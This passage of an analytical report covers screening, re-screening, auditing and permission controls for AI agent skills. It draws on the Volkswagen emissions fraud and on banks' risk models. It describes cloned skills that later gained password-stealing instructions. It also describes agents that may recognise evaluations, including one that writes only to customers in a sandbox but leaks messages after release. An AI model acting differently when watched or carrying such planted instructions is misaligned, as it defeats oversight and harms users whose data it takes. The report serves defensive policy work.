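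Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016. The figure of 40 times applies to the 2.0-litre engines. The 3.0-litre models emitted up to nine times the limit, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Volkswagen later pleaded guilty to three felonies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests* (2017). It agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, $1.5 billion in civil settlements, and much larger sums to deal with the cars.

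Researchers uncovered the problem by testing cars outside the laboratory. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted three diesel cars with portable instruments and drove them through Californian cities, along highways and over hills. Two of the cars had passed the standard laboratory cycle with about half the permitted nitrogen oxides or less. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The paper doesn't name the manufacturers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies these two cars as Volkswagens.

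The two Volkswagens stood out because of the gap between their laboratory results and their results on most roads. High emissions on the road weren't proof of cheating, since the third car was at or below the limit on most routes but exceeded it about tenfold on rural hills. One of the Volkswagens met the limit on flat stretches of highway under cruise control, so a road test confined to those conditions would have missed the problem.

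Regulators knew from that gap where to look, but they still had to find the cause. The U.S. Department of Justice says Volkswagen employees spent more than 18 months giving regulators data and explanations that pointed to innocent technical faults. According to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, the company admitted the truth in September 2015, after regulators demanded an explanation.

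The regulators then made the test harder to recognise. In a letter to manufacturers that month, EPA (2015) announced that it might add tests under any conditions drivers could reasonably expect in normal use. EPA official Chris Grundler said the agency wouldn't tell carmakers what the extra tests were, according to *EPA to Test Other Diesels* on Cars.com. Volkswagen also had to test its cars on the road with the same type of portable equipment that had exposed it.

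Marketplaces can vary their tests more freely than the EPA can. Carmakers need a published standard so that they know what to build, and customers want comparable figures. A skill marketplace can publish its rules about conduct while changing the tasks, data and decoys in each test. It can also compare behaviour in the test with behaviour in real use. If the retailer's agent writes only to customers in the sandbox but copies messages to an unknown address after release, the difference needs an explanation even if nobody can find the instruction that caused it.

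None of this measures how many malicious builders would still get through. The full pipeline's recall of 0.85 applies only to builders who weren't responding to it.

AI models can also suspect that they are being tested without a builder designing them to. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in a UK government test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed cars to behave differently when they detected a test, but a model that considers that it might be in a test may still behave the same way.

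### Skills that turned malicious after release

In 2014 Volkswagen also updated the software in cars that were already on the road. It told regulators that the update would fix durability and emissions problems, but its engineers knew that the update switched the emission controls off sooner in normal driving. An approval based on the old software was no evidence about the new version, and the only account of the change came from Volkswagen.

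Agent skills can change in the same way, and faster. On 7 August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that attackers had cloned legitimate skills, waited for people to install the harmless copies, and then added instructions to steal passwords. The article's headline gives 1.7 million downloads for one family of skills. The researchers' own account, Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, gives the dates:

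| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 July | Unchanged copies of legitimate skills had their first recorded installs on the marketplace skills.sh |
| 6 July | Malicious code entered the project that contained the skills, but not the skills themselves |
| 11 July | The skills turned malicious and reached eighth place on the marketplace's trending list |
| 1 August | Zenity Labs noticed them while running a large batch of skills in its sandbox |
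| 2 August | The marketplace's owner, Vercel, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed them |

The 1.7 million installs are the total for the whole family. They aren't unique users, as TechRadar's article also notes, and Zenity Labs doesn't know how many people the attack affected. Some installs came before the skills turned malicious, but most probably came after. On 11 July, the trending list showed 46,600 installs across six of the skills in 24 hours. If the previous six days were no busier, fewer than 300,000 installs came before the change and about 1.4 million after it.

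Even a thorough and correct check on 5 July could have approved skills that were stealing passwords a week later. The skills kept their names and install counts when their contents changed, and those counts made the malicious versions look popular and trustworthy.

The skills had been malicious for about three weeks before Zenity Labs noticed the change, but the two companies removed them within 12 hours of hearing about it. The same attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI, the main public index of Python software, and outside researchers caught one in under two hours and the other within an hour. PyPI has had longer to attract people who look for malware, which may explain the faster detection. The packages were also new uploads, and a marketplace that concentrates on new uploads can easily overlook a change to something it already lists.

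### Fixed versions, re-screening and monitoring

Organisations can protect themselves against later changes in three main ways, which fail in different places.

| Remedy | What it catches | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed versions | Changed files on their way to existing users | A version that was malicious when the user first approved it, and anything a skill fetches while running | Slower updates, including security fixes |
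| Re-screening on change | Harmful changes that the check can detect | Outside content that changes while the skill's files stay the same | A new check, and possibly a new false alarm, for each change |
| Continued monitoring | Harmful acts in real use, whatever caused them | Acts that look like ordinary use | Constant logging, and some harm before anyone responds |

Fixing a version means that a user keeps the exact files someone approved, and updates take effect only after another approval. This would have protected people who installed the cloned skills before 11 July, but anyone who installed them afterwards would have kept the malicious version. Socket, a security company, points out that an update can make a harmless skill depend on different outside software. Fixing the version would block that update, but not changes to outside content that the approved version already downloads.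 Zenity found skills that looked benign but fetched an attacker's instructions from the web when they ran.

Re-screening also protects new users, as long as it doesn't depend on the builder reporting changes. Otherwise, a builder who conceals a change would avoid the check, which is also a weakness of AgentRiskBOM's comparison of inventories. A marketplace can compute a hash of every file and screen the skill again whenever a hash changes. If the skill relies on the surrounding project, the marketplace should check that project too. In the cloned-skills case, malicious code was in the surrounding project five days before it reached the skills, so a wider check could have detected it earlier.

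The main burden of re-screening falls on reviewers. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* reports more than a million skills on skills.sh. If 2% of a million skills changed each day and each change led to a five-minute test run, about 70 sandboxes working around the clock could handle all 20,000 runs. But the full pipeline's false-positive rate of 8.3% would mean almost 1,700 false alarms a day, enough to occupy more than 200 reviewers if each alarm took an hour. A marketplace could save much of this work by showing reviewers only what had changed since the last clearance, although an old passage can have a new effect when the text around it changes.

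Re-screening skills only when they change also can't correct a mistake in the first check of a skill that stays the same. ClawHub started scanning new skills after researchers exposed several malicious campaigns in February 2026. In an analysis covering February to May, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked. Repeating checks on a schedule gives improved scanners another chance to catch such skills.

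Scheduled checks are practical if a marketplace starts with the skills that could affect the most people. Four sandboxes could test a thousand skills every day at five minutes each. A list of the thousand most popular and fastest-growing skills would have included the cloned family by 11 July. It would probably also have included another malicious skill, which had more than 250,000 installs and had gone undetected for several months before Zenity found it among the top 150 on one marketplace. Most false alarms would appear on the first day and need no second review until the skill changed.

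How often to check depends on how fast harm accumulates. After 11 July, the cloned family gained roughly 64,000 installs a day. A weekly test would have caught the change after three and a half days on average, or about 225,000 installs. A daily test would have caught it after about 32,000. These estimates assume that the test would have detected the change, which is plausible because Zenity Labs' sandbox recorded the skills collecting passwords.

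Monitoring is the only one of the three that covers real use, so it can catch systems that behaved well in every test. For the retailer's agent, it could send an alert whenever the agent writes to an address that isn't in the customer database. But the alert comes after the agent has tried to send the message and, if nothing blocks it, after the first theft. Customers' letters may also end up in logs that more employees can read. False alarms are a bigger problem than in a single scan, because every deployment produces a steady stream of harmless actions.

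Logs are useful even if nobody notices the theft as it happens. Zenity Labs advises organisations to search their network records for connections to the attackers' server and to replace any passwords the skills might have taken. An organisation without those records can't tell whether it lost anything. The theft may also be continuing, because removing a skill from a marketplace doesn't delete the copies on users' computers. TechRadar reports that users have to find and remove those themselves.

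## Audits, penalties and permissions that are enforced

Better checks catch more false claims, but they don't change what a builder gains from one that gets through. A marketplace or regulator can make false claims unprofitable by auditing the low-risk tier and penalising the builders it catches. It can also make those claims less harmful by limiting each deployment to the access its builder declared.

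### When a false claim stops paying

Let G be what a builder gains from an undeserved low tier, a the chance that someone audits the deployment, d the chance that the audit exposes the false claim, and L everything the builder then loses. Lying doesn't pay when

a × d × L > G

L includes any fine, ban or lost business, plus the gain if the builder has to give it up. The table shows how large L must be to deter two hypothetical builders if audits expose 80% of the false claims they examine. One is a company that saves $2,000 by skipping a review, and the other is a thief who expects to make $200,000 from customers' data.

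| Share of low tier audited | Chance of exposing a false claim | Loss that deters the company | Loss that deters the thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | $250,000 | $25 million |
| 5% | 4% | $50,000 | $5 million |
| 20% | 16% | $12,500 | $1.25 million |
| 100% | 80% | $2,500 | $250,000 |

Auditing 5% of the low tier is enough to keep the company honest, because it risks losing a $50,000 contract. The thief may have nothing to lose except the $200,000. If so, L equals G and the condition becomes a × d > 1, which is impossible. Even if the marketplace audited every deployment before release, the thief would succeed one time in five and make $40,000 on average, so the audits would deter the thief only if the attempt took more than $40,000 worth of effort.

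Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, derive a similar condition for people who can either earn a qualification or fake it. In their example, a loan is worth 1 to an applicant and the penalty for getting caught is 1, so a caught applicant is 2 worse off than a successful one. Earning a credential costs 0.6 and faking an asset figure costs 0.2, so faking saves 0.4. A 20% chance of detection is enough to cancel that saving. A thief has no honest way to reach the same goal, so the whole profit counts as the gain, and deterrence can stop the theft but can't move the thief to an honest alternative.

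Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also find that if everyone faces the same audit rate, the people with the least to lose are the last to stop gaming. When audits are costly, the best rate usually leaves some of them undeterred. They don't regard this as a failure of the audits, and for a lender it may not be. In triage, though, the builders who keep gaming are likely to include the anonymous thieves. False claims could become much rarer after audits begin while the most harmful ones continue.

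Audits also have to cover every answer that a builder could usefully falsify. If reviewers check only data sensitivity, a builder can understate autonomy instead. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that dividing a fixed number of inspections among features is NP-hard when people can game different, overlapping sets of features. The problem becomes tractable if the goal is only to deter gaming and each inspection has a price, with no fixed limit on the number of inspections.

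### Why some audits must be random

If reviewers audit only suspicious deployments, a builder who looks harmless faces no chance of an audit, so no penalty can deter that builder. Reviewers therefore have to audit some low-tier deployments at random.

*Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) studies agencies that allocate help such as housing partly based on what applicants report about themselves. When everyone above a fixed score gets the help, the best policy is to give every applicant who could have gained by lying the same chance of being audited. If the agency audited some lies less often than others, applicants would tell those lies instead. The agency shouldn't audit people who would have qualified whatever they answered, and it should always audit a report that can't be true. An ARC form on which the builder ticks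 the box for regulated data but scores the data as public would be such a report.

In this model, an audit always exposes a lie, and a caught liar loses the benefit and pays a fine. If the fine is c times the benefit, lying brings no expected gain when the audit rate is at least 1 / (1 + c). If the agency audits 5% of applicants, the fine must be at least 19 times the benefit. Estornell and colleagues also prove that an agency without audits can remove the incentive to lie only by ignoring self-reported answers. By the same reasoning, a triage scheme that never checks its intake forms shouldn't let the answers on them lower a deployment's risk tier.

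Random audits also measure what triage misses. A random sample of the low tier gives an unbiased estimate of how many malicious deployments it contains, provided the auditors recognise them. Auditing only the deployments that look suspicious reveals little about the rest of the tier. Random audits also supply correct labels for retraining, which would otherwise treat every missed system as safe.

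The main difficulty is the number of audits. At a base rate of 0.16%, a marketplace needs to audit 1 / 0.0016 = 625 random skills to expect one malicious skill among them. This assumes that the low tier is as risky as the whole marketplace. If triage works, malicious skills are rarer there, so more audits are needed. The second column below uses the low tier left by Truong-Le and colleagues' pipeline in the earlier example, where 24 of 91,544 skills are malicious.

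| | Triage achieves nothing | Triage works as well as the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious share of the low tier | 0.16% | 0.026% |
| Audits needed to expect one malicious skill | 625 | About 3,800 |
| Audits needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one | About 1,900 | About 11,400 |

A marketplace that finds nothing in 625 audits has learned little. It would get that result 37% of the time even if triage had no effect, and the result is compatible with up to 0.48% of the low tier being malicious. Doing 11,400 audits at an hour each would keep nearly seven people busy for a year. A smaller marketplace could pool its audits over several years, but builders and scanners would change in the meantime.

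### Auditing where harm would be greatest

A marketplace can prevent much more harm with the same number of audits by choosing powerful deployments more often. Suppose a low tier contains 90,000 skills, of which 1,000 can reach payments or customer records. Four of those 1,000 are malicious and would each cause $1 million of harm. Among the other 89,000, 20 are malicious and would each cause $10,000 of harm, bringing the total harm to $4.2 million. The marketplace can afford 500 audits, and we assume for simplicity that auditing a malicious skill always catches it before it does any harm.

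| | Equal chance for every skill | Weighted by potential harm |
|---|---|---|
| Audits of the 1,000 powerful skills | About 6 | 400 |
| Audits of the other 89,000 | About 494 | 100 |
| Malicious skills found, on average | 0.13 | 1.6 |
| Harm prevented, on average | $23,000 | $1.6 million |
| Typical error when estimating total harm | $27 million | $2.8 million |

The weighted sample still gives an unbiased estimate of the number of malicious skills if the marketplace corrects for the unequal chances of being audited. It audits two in five of the powerful skills, so each malicious one it finds there counts as 2.5. Each one it finds among the others counts as 890. The estimate remains rough, but it is about ten times as precise as one from a sample in which every skill has an equal chance.

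Every skill must have some chance of being audited, because builders could hide risky skills in any group that was never audited. The marketplace also has to judge potential harm from facts it can check, such as actual permissions and install counts. If it relied on the intake form, a false answer that lowered a builder's tier would also lower the chance of an audit.

Audits also produce false accusations. If the marketplace audited 5% of the pipeline's low tier, exposed 80% of the malicious builders it audited and wrongly accused 1% of the honest ones, it would accuse about 48 honest builders for each malicious one it caught. Automatic bans would mostly punish honest builders, so each accusation needs a second reviewer, and the accused builder needs a chance to appeal. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that an institution that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties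 and few checks, while society is better off with more checks and milder penalties.

### Article 80 of the EU AI Act

Article 80 covers providers that use the Article 6(3) filter to class a listed system as not high-risk. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the procedure, which the July 2026 amendments left unchanged:

1. A national market surveillance authority that has "sufficient reason" to think the system is high-risk evaluates its classification.
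2. If the system is high-risk, the authority orders the provider to bring it into compliance and can set a deadline.
3. A provider that misses the deadline faces fines, and the authority can restrict the system or have it withdrawn from the market.
4. A provider that misclassified the system to get around the requirements faces fines even if it then complies.

Authorities need a "sufficient reason" to begin a formal evaluation, so they evaluate in response to suspicion. They may also perform "appropriate checks" using the EU register, which seems to allow random sampling but doesn't require it. The procedure doesn't directly cover a provider that describes its system as outside the listed areas altogether, since that provider never uses the filter. The authority would have to rely on its other powers.

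Article 80 refers to Article 99 for the size of the fines without naming a paragraph. The maximum is probably the one for breaches of providers' obligations, which is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. The 2026 amendments extended this lower limit to "small mid-caps", the next size up. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fell from €15 million to €3 million.

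Under the deterrence condition, these limits mean that deterring a small company can require a much higher chance of detection than deterring a large one. A hypothetical large company with a turnover of €1 billion would save €500,000 by misclassifying a system. If caught, it could be fined up to €30 million and would still have to comply, so a chance of about 1.6% is enough to deter it. A small company with a turnover of €2 million that would save €50,000 could be fined at most €60,000 and would also have to comply, so the chance has to be above 45%.

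Both calculations assume that the authority can prove intent and imposes the maximum fine. A provider that says it made an honest mistake and promptly corrects it pays no fine for the misclassification. If authorities could prove intent in only a quarter of cases, the chance of detection needed for deterrence would rise to about 6% for the large company and 77% for the small one. Authorities can also fine a provider up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, with the same concessions for smaller companies, for giving them incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. An authority that requests the provider's written assessment can therefore penalise false statements in the reply without first proving why the provider misclassified the system.

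The amendments also gave the European Commission's AI Office new enforcement powers over some systems, according to the official text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms. It can inspect premises, order access to a system and charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses to cooperate. None of this has really been tested on the listed uses, because their high-risk requirements don't apply yet.

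### Builders beyond the reach of a fine

A fine works only if the authority can identify the builder and collect the money. The AI Act applies to providers outside the EU that sell there, but an authority can't collect from a provider whose name and country it doesn't know. The information listed for the register includes the provider's name, address and contact details, but not proof of identity.

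Marketplaces usually penalize attackers by removing their skills, but attackers have already republished removed skills under new names. If a new account is free, a ban adds almost nothing to L. Publisher verification, in which a marketplace checks a person's identity documents or a company's registration, makes a ban harder to escape and gives the police and victims someone to pursue.

Verification also lets a marketplace connect all of one publisher's deployments. One publisher was responsible for 85 of the 157 malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed. Suppose a random audit has a 4% chance of exposing each skill, as in the second row of the first table. If the publisher spreads the skills over 85 unconnected accounts, audits remove three or four. But the chance of exposing at least one is 1 − 0.96⁸⁵, or about 97%, and a marketplace that knows they all belong to one publisher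 can then remove all 85. Connecting accounts does little against a publisher who needs only one skill.

Criminals can steal an identity, pay someone to lend theirs or take over an honest publisher's account. Microsoft found that attackers had impersonated real businesses to get valid software certificates. A marketplace can use a verified name to identify whom to hold responsible, but the name shouldn't lower a deployment's risk score by much, because anyone who stole the account would then get a low risk tier too.

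Honest people also have reasons to publish under a pseudonym, and a database of identity documents is a target for thieves. A marketplace can limit both problems by requiring identity verification only for powerful deployments. A hobbyist could anonymously publish a skill that reformats text, but would have to prove their identity before publishing one that reads e-mail.

### Permissions that the platform enforces

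A platform can also limit an agent to the access its builder declares it needs. If the furniture retailer's builder declares that the agent can't issue refunds, the platform gives the agent no way to issue them. Even if the builder designed the agent to issue refunds, it then can't, and it breaks if it can't work without them.

An Android app lists the permissions it may need in a file called a manifest, and the operating system blocks access to protected resources, such as the camera or contacts, that aren't on the list. Since 2015, Android has also asked users to approve sensitive permissions while they are using the app. Chrome applies a similar rule to browser extensions, which must declare the websites whose contents they need to read. Agent skills often have no such barrier, because their scripts run with the user's access.

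With enforcement, a tool that the builder didn't declare wouldn't work, which closes the gap left by AgentRiskBOM's comparison of inventories. The platform can also enforce some safeguards. If the builder states on the form that staff approve every reply, the platform can hold each reply until a staff member releases it, although it can't make that person read it carefully.

Narrow permissions also reduce what a thief can gain. Suppose the retailer has 100,000 customers, whose data would be worth $200,000 to the thief. If the platform lets the agent open only the records of customers who have just written in, about 200 a day, a thief discovered after a week will have reached 1,400 records, worth $2,800. With a 4% chance of exposure, the loss needed to deter the thief falls from $5 million to $70,000. Even if the thief is not deterred, the other 98.6% of the customers' records are safe.

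Some harm remains possible within narrow permissions:

- **Misuse of access that the task requires.** An agent that answers customers has to see some of their details and write to them.
- **Harmful output.** An agent that can only write replies can still tell customers to pay the wrong account. A system that ranks job applicants can discriminate without any unusual access.
- **Combined access.** Two deployments with modest permissions may be dangerous together, so the platform should also assess what one publisher's deployments can do as a group.
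- **Requests that are too broad.** Honest builders may ask for more access than they need so that nothing breaks, and users get used to agreeing.

Requests for broad permissions also fill the high-risk tier with harmless deployments. A platform can discourage these requests by withdrawing permissions that a deployment doesn't use. Enforcement therefore gives triage reliable information about how much harm a deployment could do, but not about what its builder intends.

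### What banks did when they modelled their own risk

Banking is a large test of how self-interested organisations declare risk. Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, which is shareholders' money that can absorb losses, and riskier loans require more of it. Under Basel II, an international standard that Germany introduced in 2007, large banks could estimate how likely a borrower was to default using their own models, once supervisors had approved each one. A lower estimate meant a lower capital requirement.

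Banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, which Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) used in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*. Some companies had loans from one bank that had already moved its loan and another that was waiting for approval. Both banks estimated the probability that the company would default within a year, but only the first bank's estimate affected its capital requirement.

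For the same company in the same year, banks' estimates of default rates were 22% to 29% lower when they affected capital requirements than when they didn't. This reduced capital requirements by 12.5% to 17.5%. The loans weren't safer, since their losses and interest rates were similar or higher. Using actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates would have raised the capital required for loans under the new system by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

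Several findings suggest that banks underestimated risk because of incentives rather than bad luck. Underestimation was worst where a lower estimate saved the most capital, and among banks that were short of capital. Interest rates also reflected the risk better than the reported estimates did, which suggests that the banks knew about the risk. But Behn and colleagues found no significant change in a bank's estimate when an existing loan moved to the new system. Underestimation was worse for loans made after the reform, so banks don't seem to have simply lowered the estimates on their old loans.

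Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, found a similar pattern in the United States, where banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same loans. They used quarterly reports from 15 banks between 2010 and 2013 on large loans that several banks had made jointly, and compared each bank's estimate with the median for the same loan. Estimated default probability differed by up to one percentage point between banks with low and high capital, enough for a 33% change in a typical loan's risk-weighted value, on which capital requirements depend.

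The pattern remained when Plosser and Santos allowed for lasting differences between banks, such as greater optimism at banks with less capital. It was also stronger for privately owned borrowers, which outsiders know less about. The comparison can't reveal a bias that all the banks share, because the median would also be too low.

These banks still understated risk, even though they were identifiable, licensed and supervised, their models had been approved in advance, and the performance of their loans eventually revealed whether the estimates were right. One reason may be that there was "no specified penalty for poor model performance", as Plosser and Santos put it, so L was small even when the error was visible.

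The banks closely resemble builders who understate risk to avoid paperwork. They used their discretion where it saved the most, which supports the expectation that self-classified AI systems will cluster just below a tier boundary. Regulators could copy the researchers' method and ask for an explanation when two agencies buy the same AI product for the same purpose but declare different risks. They can also compare a builder's declared risk with how it acts when its own money is at stake, as Behn and colleagues did with interest rates. A company that calls its system low-risk but buys expensive insurance against its failures should have to explain the mismatch.

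These checks are much weaker against malicious builders than against banks. A bank that skews its estimates still expects to be in business next year, while a malicious builder can lie about everything and disappear. Loan defaults are common enough to reveal a bias across thousands of loans, but a malicious skill may be the only one of its kind, with no second builder's description to compare against. The banking studies therefore show how much self-interest can distort declared risk even under supervision, but they can't show how much a determined criminal would misreport.

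In a later review, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) favour simpler rules such as a leverage ratio, which sets a minimum amount of capital without relying on a bank's risk estimates. The equivalent for AI deployments would be controls that apply in every tier, such as enforced permissions and logs that the builder can't edit. Honest builders of harmless systems would face some unnecessary controls, but no builder could remove the controls by giving a false answer on the intake form.
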